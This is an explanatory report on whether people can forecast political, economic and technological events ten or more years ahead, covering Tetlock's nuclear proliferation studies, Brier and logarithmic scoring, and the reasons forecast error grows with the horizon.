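# Can people predict events ten years ahead? Evidence on short-range and long-range forecasting

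## What is being asked, and who disagrees

Forecasting means stating in advance how likely an event is. Some people do this with measurable skill for political and economic events a few months away. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do it for events ten or more years away. An example of a short-range question is which party will win Estonia's parliamentary election in March 2027, and an example of a long-range question is which states will have nuclear weapons in twenty-five years.

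The Estonian question needs a definition of "win", which could mean taking the most seats or supplying the prime minister. ERR News, the English-language service of Estonia's public broadcaster, reported in *President Ülle Madise calls parliamentary election* that polling day is 7 March 2027. Its *Ratings* article on the four weeks to 29 November 2026 gave figures from the pollster Norstat of 25.5% for the Centre Party, 20.4% for Isamaa and 18.8% for the Social Democrats. On those numbers the Centre Party would take 29 of the 101 seats, more than any other party but far short of a majority. The count will show which party took the most seats, but the choice of prime minister will depend on coalition talks, and the job could go to a party that came second or third.

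A question *resolves* when its outcome is settled, so that someone can score the forecast. Writing a question that resolves cleanly is harder than it sounds, as questions about nuclear weapons show. In 1988 and again in 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked forecasters how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons and to back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so under this wording it changed status only in 1998, when it carried out five tests. Israel never counted, because it has never formally admitted to having nuclear weapons. A looser question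 about which states "have the bomb" would have resolved differently for both countries.

Tetlock and colleagues apply the clairvoyance test, which requires that a person who could see the future be able to answer a question without asking what it means. Many old forecasts fail it. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed a number of them in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that makes long-range forecasts for its own grants. One forecast from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements. But forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

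A vaguely worded question can still be resolved if it names a judge. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether either of two groups would have "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its low-energy nuclear reaction technology (a descendant of cold fusion) produced excess heat. Two named people would decide, or a panel of three physicists if they disagreed. Forecasters therefore had to predict how the judges would rule as well as whether the technology worked.

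The *forecasting horizon* is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. It depends on when the forecast is made, so forecasts on the same question can have different horizons. A forecast of the winner of the Estonian election had a horizon of fourteen months if it was made in January 2026, but has one of three months if it is made in December 2026. The long wait for outcomes is the main practical obstacle to research on long-range forecasting. The twenty-five-year forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1997 could not be fully checked until 2022, and the same people's estimates of the risk of nuclear war within a hundred years may not be resolved until 2097.

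In this report, a *long-range forecast* is one that looks ten or more years ahead, the same threshold Muehlhauser uses. The EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* entry notes that there is no generally agreed definition, and this causes confusion. For example, Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is often cited on this subject, but it mostly used "long-term" to mean three to five years.

### What it takes to count as predicting

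People can easily predict some things ten years ahead, such as that the world's population will be above five billion. Researchers therefore want to know whether forecasters can beat a *baseline*, meaning a simple rule that takes no insight to apply, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue".

For an election, a natural baseline is that the party leading the polls will win. In December 2026 that rule points to the Centre Party. In the survey that ended on 3 January 2026, which ERR News covered in an earlier *Ratings* article, Isamaa led the Centre Party by 28.2% to 20.7%, so the same rule pointed to Isamaa. If "win" means taking the most seats, at least one of those answers is wrong. Suppose the Centre Party does come first. A forecaster who said so in January beat the baseline, and one who says so in December only matched it. (The December lead is not entirely safe either: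 it is 5.1 points, and Isamaa has lost 3.9 points in seven weeks.)

The starting point for the nuclear question is a *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. Tetlock's two rounds contained 42 questions with a twenty-five-year horizon, and the answer to five of them was "yes" (one for India, two for Pakistan and two for North Korea), a base rate of 12%. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been right on 37 of the 42 without any foresight. To do better, a forecaster had to pick out Pakistan and North Korea without also picking Libya, Taiwan and Brazil.

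The base rate also depends on which countries are counted. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, which nobody suspects of wanting nuclear weapons. If they had included all of the roughly 200 states, the base rate would have dropped to a percent or two, and always predicting "no change" would have looked almost unbeatable.

The answer to "can people predict?" always depends partly on who picks the questions. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives an example at each extreme of difficulty. Practically nobody can predict better than anyone else whether the US stock market will rise tomorrow, while practically everybody can say correctly that a nuclear war will not kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. Neither question separates good forecasters from bad ones, so IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran its forecasting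 tournaments on questions about events that specialists had judged in advance to be between 10% and 90% likely, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013.

A forecasting tournament is a competition in which many people or teams give probabilities for the same events and the organisers score them. The word *superforecaster* comes from IARPA's tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put its most accurate people together in elite groups. A superforecaster is someone whom organisers have selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to Open Philanthropy, most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, so being a superforecaster shows skill over that range.

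A *domain expert* is a person with professional knowledge of the subject. People qualify through training, a job or publications, whether or not their forecasts are accurate. Tetlock's 1997 forecasters, for example, counted as proliferation experts if they said they had spent much of their career studying nuclear weapons and had written on the topic. A person can be both an expert and a superforecaster, but many experts on uranium enrichment have never had a forecast scored, and many superforecasters know little about the subject.

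### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues sort opinion on long-range forecasting into two camps, which they call Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. They describe both as ideal types, so real people may hold views in between.

Radical sceptics argue that societies are extremely sensitive to small causes. On this view, a tiny difference today can change the course of history, but our measurements are too crude and the world too noisy for anyone to spot which difference will matter. After a disruption, nobody can tell whether events will return to their old course (a coup fails and the old government carries on) or move further from it (one protest sets off ten more). The sceptics conclude that a good long-range forecasting record is due to luck and won't last. Tetlock and colleagues cite Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on risk, and the political economist Mark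 Blyth among the writers who hold this view. In a 2011 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Taleb and Blyth treated the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt as a "black swan", Taleb's term for a rare and momentous event that nobody could have foreseen from past experience.

Meliorists think that forecasts can be improved, within limits. They agree that accuracy tends to fall as forecasts reach further ahead, but they think it falls faster in some areas than in others, because many social systems resist disturbances and stay stable for long periods. How long the stability lasts depends on outside shocks, and they think some of those are partly foreseeable too. Tetlock and colleagues compare forecasters to a structural engineer, who cannot predict the date a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk grows with the slope, the soil and the severity of storms. On this view, someone might reasonably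 forecast slow changes, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, over twenty-five years without being able to predict who will be president of the United States by then.

The meliorist position is much easier to defend. It allows for success on some subjects and failure on others, so almost any mixed result fits it, whereas a single solid case of long-range skill would damage the radical sceptic's position. It also matters that Tetlock wrote both descriptions, since his own work belongs on the meliorist side. Taleb's own statements are sometimes narrower than the position named after him. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that "there are some environments in which rare events are simply not predictable", and concluded that institutions should carry less debt and more spare capacity to survive surprises. That statement allows that people can forecast well in other environments.

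Taleb has a further objection that has little to do with how far ahead a forecast looks. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) pointed out that a yes-or-no question leaves out the size of what happens. "Will there be a naval clash in the South China Sea?" has only two possible answers, but the harm from a clash could range from a dented hull to a war between China and the United States, and nearly all the expected harm may come from the rarest and worst cases. Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about what follows from this. In 2022 Taleb and other co-authors dismissed superforecasting as a "masquerade". After Tetlock answered, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment fails to reflect the risk of extreme events and that tournaments are incompatible with the statistical methods for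 studying such events.

In their 2022 answer, Tetlock and colleagues concede a good deal of this. They say that nobody designed the tournaments to measure extreme risks, and that they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. But they argue that nobody can avoid using probabilities. A government cannot prepare for every disaster someone can describe, so it has to choose among them by judging which are more likely. If it refuses to judge, anyone can stop genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider by telling a frightening enough story. This seems right, but it shows only that better estimates of rare disasters would be useful. Tetlock and colleagues admit that no one had tested whether superforecasters can produce them.

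Sceptics of ten-year forecasting most often quote a sentence from *Superforecasting* (2015, p. 243), in which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there is "no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years out", apart from some lucky hits and "the excruciatingly obvious", such as that there will be conflicts. They blamed the sensitivity of complex systems to small causes, and added that in Tetlock's earlier research the accuracy of experts had declined "toward chance five years out". In 2015, evidence was lacking more because hardly anyone had looked for it than because people had looked and found no skill. Four years later, Muehlhauser still could not find a large and varied collection of ten-year forecasts that anyone had scored without serious flaws. Later sections test how well the five-year figures support a claim about ten years.

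Much of the planning for artificial intelligence depends on the answer. Governments, companies and charities are choosing laws, investments and research programmes based partly on what they expect AI systems will be able to do in five to thirty years. If the 2015 claim holds for technology as well as politics, those expectations deserve little more trust than a simple baseline.

Both camps can explain away almost any result, as Tetlock and colleagues admit in the 2023 paper. Sceptics can say that the questions were too easy, and meliorists can say that the forecasters were rushed or had too little training. To address this, the paper proposes that each side commit to numerical predictions before the next study. A sceptic might bet that experts have no advantage over educated non-experts beyond five years, give or take 0.1 of a standard deviation. A meliorist might bet on an advantage of 0.2,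 give or take 0.15. These illustrative ranges overlap, so a small study with a middling result would not change either side's view.

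## How a forecasting record is scored

A probability is hard to judge from a single outcome. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been good, because such events fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts, use a formula called a *scoring rule* to calculate a penalty for each from the stated probability and the outcome, and average the penalties.

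### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

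Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and states the probability f, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)². This is smallest, at 0.21, when f is 0.7, her real belief. If she claims to be certain the event will happen, her expected penalty rises to 0.30. If the gap were not squared, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do better by exaggerating.

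A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with the first attempt to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

The *logarithmic score* is also proper. The penalty is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. The two rules differ most when something happens that a forecaster had called nearly impossible:

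| Stated probability of an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier score is almost the same whether the forecaster gave it a probability of 1% or 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, each tenfold cut in that probability adds another 2.3 to the penalty, and a single event that the forecaster had given no chance makes the score for the whole record infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from day-ahead forecasts of solar flares by several agencies. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587.

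The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought the logarithmic score should be rejected because it makes giving a 0% chance to something that then happens "an unforgivable sin". His objection is reasonable for solar flares but weaker for catastrophes, where a government might spend ten times as much on a 1% risk as on a 0.1% risk and needs to know which figure is closer. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for that reason when the aim is to stop forecasters from missing cataclysms.

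Logarithmic scoring can be awkward to apply, as it was in Tetlock and colleagues' own study. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and were told to round down to zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers replaced each 0% with 1% and each 100% with 99% before taking logarithms. The scores depend partly on this choice. If the researchers had replaced 0% with 0.1% instead, the penalty for each event that happened after a forecaster had put it at zero would have been 6.91 rather than 4.61.

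Neither rule gives strong evidence of skill when an event is so rare that it has not happened yet. In 1997 Tetlock also asked forecasters for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten and within twenty-five years. The proliferation experts gave lower probabilities than the other forecasters. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the experts had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The experts would have scored worse on both rules, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 and a logarithmic score of 3.21 against 2.63. One event would have reversed the ranking, so the experts' lead on this question is weak evidence that they understood the risk better.

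### Calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions

A Brier score mixes several things together. Statisticians can split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. To measure calibration error, one groups the forecasts by stated probability, squares the gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened, and averages over all the forecasts. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is measured as the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of events that happened across all the questions. *Uncertainty* is the base rate multiplied by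 one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

Suppose the events in 10 of 100 questions happen. A forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.81 on each of those 10 questions and 0.01 on each of the other 90, for an average of 0.09. Her calibration is perfect, because 10% of the events she gave a probability of 10% happened, but her discrimination is zero, because she gave every question the same probability. Her score equals the uncertainty, 0.1 × 0.9.

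A second forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of the ten events that happen and 5% to each of the other ninety. He scores 0.25 on each of the ten and 0.0025 on each of the ninety, for an average of about 0.027. His discrimination is perfect, and his whole error comes from calibration. He should have been much more confident, since all the events he put at 50% happened and none of those he put at 5% did. His score is far better than the first forecaster's, even though her calibration is perfect.

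The *skill score* expresses this as the share of a baseline's error that a forecaster removes, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. With "always say 10%" as the baseline, the second forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.027/0.09, or about 0.70. Perfect forecasts would score 1, and anyone who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. This table adds two more forecasters who answer the same 100 questions:

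| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0% every time | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Says 10% every time | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says 30% for 20 questions (6 events happen) and 5% for 80 (4 happen) | 0.080 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| Says 50% for the ten events that happen and 5% for the rest | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.70 |

The forecaster in the third row is probably closer to a skilled forecaster in practice. She is perfectly calibrated and has found a group of questions where the event is six times as likely as elsewhere, yet she removes only 11% of the baseline's error. When events are rare, a useful ability to spot the riskier cases can improve the Brier score only slightly.

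Some researchers measure discrimination with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The AUC ignores calibration, so someone who says 2% for everything that happens and 1% for everything else gets a perfect 1. Open Philanthropy reproduced a chart that uses the AUC to show the Good Judgment Project's accuracy.

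### Comparing scores across horizons

Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.09 when a tenth of the events happen. When half of them happen, that person says 50% and scores 0.25. The forecaster knows nothing about the individual questions in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the base rates.

This matters for long-range forecasting because base rates usually change with the horizon. More countries can acquire nuclear weapons in twenty-five years than in five. Of Tetlock's 42 proliferation questions, the answer was "yes" to one after five years, four after ten and five after twenty-five. Someone who knew those totals and always stated the base rate would have scored 0.023 at five years, 0.086 at ten and 0.105 at twenty-five. Without the base rates, those scores would suggest that accuracy had collapsed. A forecaster who scored 0.05 at all three horizons would seem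 equally good throughout, but their error would be more than twice the baseline's at five years and less than half of it at twenty-five.

Skill scores allow a fairer comparison, but they have their own problems. One is that a base-rate baseline normally uses the frequency with which the events actually occurred. Tetlock and colleagues call this an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that frequency. A "no change" baseline needs no hindsight, but it is easier to beat. In the example above, the error of the forecaster in the third row is 20% lower than that of "no change" and 11% lower than that of the base rate.

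Another problem is that the skill score is not a proper scoring rule, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) points out. Suppose a contest calculates a separate skill score for each question, using a baseline of 10%, and then averages the scores. If the event does not happen, the baseline's penalty is only 0.01, and dividing by such a small number turns even a modest error into a very bad score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% would therefore get her best expected score by saying about 1%. This incentive mostly disappears if the organisers add up the forecaster's penalties and the baseline's penalties over many questions before dividing one total by the other.

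The way people choose questions can also distort a baseline. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes test questions that researchers generated from news articles. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Any sensible base rate would be close to zero, but the answer was yes, because the question came from a report that it had happened. A forecaster who knew where the questions came from could score well by saying yes to oddly specific ones. Anyone who writes questions about past events while knowing the outcomes can make the same mistake.

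### Forecasts of a date

Many long-range forecasts are about when an event will happen. A complete forecast gives the probability that it will happen by each possible year, such as 20% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2060. Once the event has happened, a scorer can treat this as a separate yes-or-no forecast for each year and add up the Brier scores. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this total, the *continuous ranked probability score*, as the most popular score in meteorology for quantities such as temperature. If a forecaster names a single year with certainty, the total is the number of years she was off by.

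A forecast of when an event will happen is harder to score before the event has happened. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, build scores that test only the part of a forecast covering dates that have already passed. In the logarithmic version, the penalty is −ln(1 − F), where F is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by now.

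Suppose that in 2016 two people forecast when another country would test its first nuclear weapon. One gave a 30% chance by the end of 2025 and the other gave 80%. No new country tested one by then, so their penalties are 0.36 and 1.61. Their forecasts for 2030 or 2050 don't affect these scores yet. A third person, who said it would never happen, has a perfect score of zero, but that penalty will become infinite if it ever happens. An early score can therefore show that someone expected an event too soon, but not yet that someone expects it too late.

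A forecasting record should be scored on all its forecasts, including those of events that have not happened yet. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows why with a simulation in which invented forecasters predict when each of 10,000 products will fail. One forecaster has the best information and uses it correctly. Another has the same information but consistently expects failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If only those are scored, the second forecaster gets the best result, with an average penalty of 0.237 against 0.315 for the first. This happens because the products that have already failed are mostly the ones that failed early, which favours early predictions. When Taggart and colleagues included every product and scored all the deadlines up to a cut-off, the first forecaster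 got the best result.

The same error is easy to make with old predictions about technology. Suppose someone in 1965 predicted that both mobile phones and commercial fusion power would exist by 1990. A reviewer who looks only at inventions that now exist will score the prediction about phones and leave out the one about fusion.

Even with a sound method, the ranking of forecasters can change over time. In the simulation, one forecaster had good information but expected failures too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. At a six-month cut-off the first was ahead, with a score of 0.380 to the second's 0.440. At twelve months the first was behind, with 0.943 to 0.920.

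Taggart and colleagues prove that one can score a median date early but not a mean date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the median was 2020 and the event had not happened by the end of 2025, the forecast was already off by more than five years. If the median was 2040, there was no error to count yet. A mean date also depends on how the forecaster spreads probability over the distant future. Two people can give the same probability for every year up to 2025 and still have mean dates decades apart, and nothing that happens before 2026 can show which is right.

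### Many questions, few independent tests

A record of 100 forecasts may contain far fewer than 100 independent tests of skill. Suppose a researcher asks in 2026 what Taiwan's exports, world chip prices, China's defence budget and the cost of insuring ships in the Taiwan Strait will be in 2036. A war over Taiwan would decide most of the answers, so forecasters would do well or badly on most of the questions depending on whether they had expected the war.

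Even weakly related questions can provide much less information than unrelated ones. If N questions have the same correlation r between their penalties, the average penalty is about as reliable as an average over N / (1 + (N − 1)r) unrelated questions. For 100 questions with a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine unrelated questions. Longer horizons probably make this worse, since they leave more time for a large shock to affect every question in the set.

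In Tetlock's proliferation questions, for example, the five "yes" answers at twenty-five years came from only three changes, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both 1988 and 1997. Even those three were not fully independent, since Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's. Yet when Tetlock and colleagues tested whether experts had done better than non-experts, they treated 42 questions at three horizons as 126 observations. The experts may well have done better, but the usual statistical tests overstate how sure one can be of that.

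Few researchers correct for this. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts, assumes in its statistical tests that the questions are independent, and acknowledges that this could overstate confidence in differences between systems. Its questions come from many subjects and sources, which should reduce the problem. Giving every forecaster the same questions also helps, because a question that is hard for everyone then affects all the scores alike. But using the same questions doesn't help when forecasters disagree about the shock itself.

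### Seven obstacles to learning from old forecasts

All these methods need forecasts that someone can score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gave seven reasons why it is difficult to learn much of value from the long-range forecasting exercises of the past:

1. The wording is often too vague. A forecast from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to check. A forecast from 1964 expected a "central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.
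2. The data may be missing even if the wording is precise. In 1967 someone forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.
3. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Being right half the time is a poor result for someone who claimed 90% confidence and a fine one for someone who claimed 50%.
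4. There is usually no baseline. In Tetlock's earlier research, a question might ask whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. Most old forecasts have no fixed set of answers, and nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time.
5. The forecasters had little reason to try hard. In many exercises there was no concrete plan to check the results, and competing forecasters seldom answered the same questions. Some studies that did plan to check used a scoring rule that was not proper.
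6. It is hard to tell why some forecasts did better than others. To find out whether a method works, researchers would need to assign forecasters to methods at random, and they hardly ever did.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts that people want to make now. Open Philanthropy's staff write theirs quickly while preparing grants, often without precise wording or a clear base rate. Tetlock wrote his questions with much more care, so his forecasters' accuracy may not carry over.

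Some of these reasons matter more than others. Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score, whereas weak incentives only make a bad score harder to interpret, because the forecaster might have done better with more effort. Tetlock's questions from 1988 and 1997 avoid several of these obstacles because they had precise wording, numerical probabilities and usable baselines. But his forecasters answered anonymously and spent only about a minute on each country. Nobody can randomly assign people to become nuclear proliferation experts, either, so any advantage the experts had might come from something other than their expertise.

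Some readers of Muehlhauser's article objected that the question in its title is too general. One, who had traded in prediction markets for years, pointed out that a graph of accuracy against horizon would be high and flat for questions about whether the Sun will still exist, and low and flat for coin tosses. He added that an unbiased average would require listing and weighting every fact about the future, which is impossible.

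Others thought he was giving up too easily, because people care about only a small share of all possible facts, and researchers could sort those into types and measure how predictable each type is. Their view seems better. There may be no single answer to whether long-range forecasting is feasible, but researchers can use a scored record to measure how far ahead anyone can beat a baseline on border changes, or on the cost of solar panels.

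## Why forecasts get worse with distance

A long-range forecast can fail because many small shocks add up, because a tiny initial error multiplies, because an event that is unlikely in any one year becomes more likely over many years, or because the process behind the forecast changes. Some of these mechanisms make a forecast worthless within weeks, while others leave it useful even after decades.

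### Shocks that add up

A *random walk* is a quantity that moves by a random amount each year, whatever it did before. Exchange rates behave roughly like this. The best forecast is "no change", and its typical error after h years is

typical error = σ × √h

where σ is the typical move in one year. Shocks partly cancel each other, so the error grows more slowly than time. If a currency typically moves 8% in a year, "no change" will be off by about 8% after one year, 16% after four and 25% after ten. Nobody can beat "no change" on a random walk at any horizon, so the error grows even though forecasters never had any skill to lose.

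Other quantities tend to return to an average. Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, model a country's economic growth as its average plus the remaining effects of past shocks. A forecaster can know only the shocks that have already happened. The further ahead she looks, the more of the relevant shocks are still to come, and the closer her best forecast is to the average. Suppose half of any deviation from average growth carries over to the following year. If growth is 2 points above average now, the best forecast is 1 point above average for next year, half a point for the year after, and 0.002 points for the tenth year.

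In this simple case, with the long-run average as the baseline, the best possible skill score for a forecast h years ahead is r^(2h), where r is the share of a deviation that carries over from one year to the next. If r is 0.5, the best forecast removes 25% of the baseline's squared error at one year, 6% at two years and about a millionth at ten. If r is 0.95, it removes 90% at one year and 36% at ten.

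### Small errors that multiply

Even if no new shocks arrive, a forecast can fail because nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. If the error doubles every d days,

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. A forecast is worthless once its error is as large as the gap between two randomly chosen weather situations (*Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, 2017). If the starting error is an eighth of that gap, the forecast lasts 15 days. Each halving of the starting error adds five days, so adding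 50 days would require measurements about a thousand times as precise. This helps explain the slow but steady progress of forecasts, which gained about one day of range per decade over four decades, according to the World Meteorological Organization's review *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction*.

When errors grow exponentially, there is no absolute limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach, because more precise measurements always extend it somewhat. But *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows that there is a limit if smaller errors grow sufficiently faster than larger ones. Suppose an error takes four days to grow from half the size that ruins a forecast to the full size, two days to grow from a quarter to a half, one day from an eighth to a quarter, and so on. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, which never exceeds eight days, so the forecast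 fails by then however precise the measurements are.

Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues used two modern global models to look for such a limit and put it at about two weeks. Kerry Emanuel, a co-author, told Penn State that nobody can predict the weather beyond some horizon "even in principle". The team found that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend forecasts by at most five days, even with a nearly perfect model. The gain would be nearly 17 days if errors of every size doubled every five days. The *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) acknowledges that other researchers questioned the experiments.

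Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week figure by adjusting the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched weather that had already happened in 2020. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Some of the adjustments seem to have corrected GraphCast's own faults. They cut its error at ten days by 86%, but when a second model started from the same conditions, its error fell by 21% at most. The true limit may lie beyond two weeks, but forecasters can't use this method in real time because it requires knowing the outcome.

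Forecasters can sometimes predict large-scale patterns without tracking small details. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several AI weather models forecast well even though tiny disturbances grow far more slowly in them than in physics-based models. To find out why, they studied a simplified system with a few slow, large-scale variables and many fast, small-scale ones. An AI model trained on only the large-scale variables, at coarse time steps, forecast them about seven times as well as one trained on all the variables. They think the coarse model learned how small scales affect large ones without inheriting the small scales' fast-growing errors.

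Errors in forecasts of a chaotic system can also grow slowly. *Impact of tropical teleconnections on the long-range predictability of the atmosphere* (2023) uses a simplified model whose tropical part imitates El Niño, the irregular warming of the Pacific. Errors in that part take about seven years to grow 2.7-fold, so a 5% error would become 21% after a decade. Real El Niño forecasts have other sources of error, but the example shows that knowing a system is chaotic is not enough to know how far ahead it can be predicted.

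### Risks that compound

If an event has a probability p of happening each year, the *cumulative risk*, the probability that it happens at least once in T years, is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

A risk of 1% a year comes to 10% over ten years, 22% over twenty-five and 63% over a century. Adding the yearly risks would overstate the risk for the century at 100%, and averaging them would understate it at 1%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

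Compounding magnifies disagreements about annual probabilities. If one forecaster thinks the risk of a war is 0.5% a year and another thinks it is 2%, their forecasts for next year differ by 1.5 percentage points. Their forecasts for the next twenty-five years are 12% and 40%, a difference of 28 points.

Very long horizons can make a question easier again. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the outcome is most uncertain at about 69 years, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%. After 300 years it is 95%, so "yes" is a fairly safe answer.

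The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, that the years are independent, and that p is known. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of a nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. Her average is 1%, which gives 63% over a century in the formula. But her probability for the century should be 51%, the average of 18% for the lower risk and 84% for the higher one. The higher risk doesn't make up for the lower one because the cumulative probability can't exceed 100%.

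### Changes in the process, and rare events

The calculations so far assume that the future works like the past. The longer the horizon, the more likely that something such as a revolution, a new technology or a new monetary policy will change the process being forecast. If the chance of such a change is 5% a year, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten years and 72% over twenty-five.

Suppose a country's growth normally varies by about 2 points around its average, and a change would shift that average by 3 points. If q is the probability that one such shift has happened by the target year, the expected squared error of a forecast based on the old average is

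2² + q × 3²

The typical error is then 2.1 points one year ahead, 2.8 points ten years ahead and 3.2 points twenty-five years ahead. The error would grow more in a forecast of the economy's size, because a wrong growth rate adds to it every year.

Most countries' two-year growth forecasts stayed close to a stable average in the 1990s, but Isiklar and Lahiri found that the forecasts for Ireland gradually rose while those for Japan gradually fell. Forecasters were revising their estimates of normal growth in the two countries as they saw their errors.

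Rare events can also account for most of the total error. The Economist's *GDP predictions are reliable only in the short term* analysed 100,000 growth forecasts for 15 rich countries. The average error was 0.4 points about four months before the end of the forecast year, 0.8 points at 12 months and 1.3 points at 22 months. But forecasts made 22 months before the end of a downturn missed by 3.7 points on average. If one year in ten were a downturn, and errors in the other nine averaged about 1 point, the downturn would contribute nearly 60% of the squared error.

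### What keeps some things predictable

Feedback can stop errors from growing. Central banks raise interest rates to bring down high inflation, and high wheat prices lead farmers to plant more, which lowers prices. In the earlier example, where half of each deviation carries over, the typical error levels off at about 1.15 times the typical yearly shock. In a random walk, it reaches 3.2 times that shock after ten years. But the same feedback erases the effects of today's conditions, so someone who knows a lot about the economy in 2026 can predict growth in 2036 little better than someone who knows only the average growth rate.

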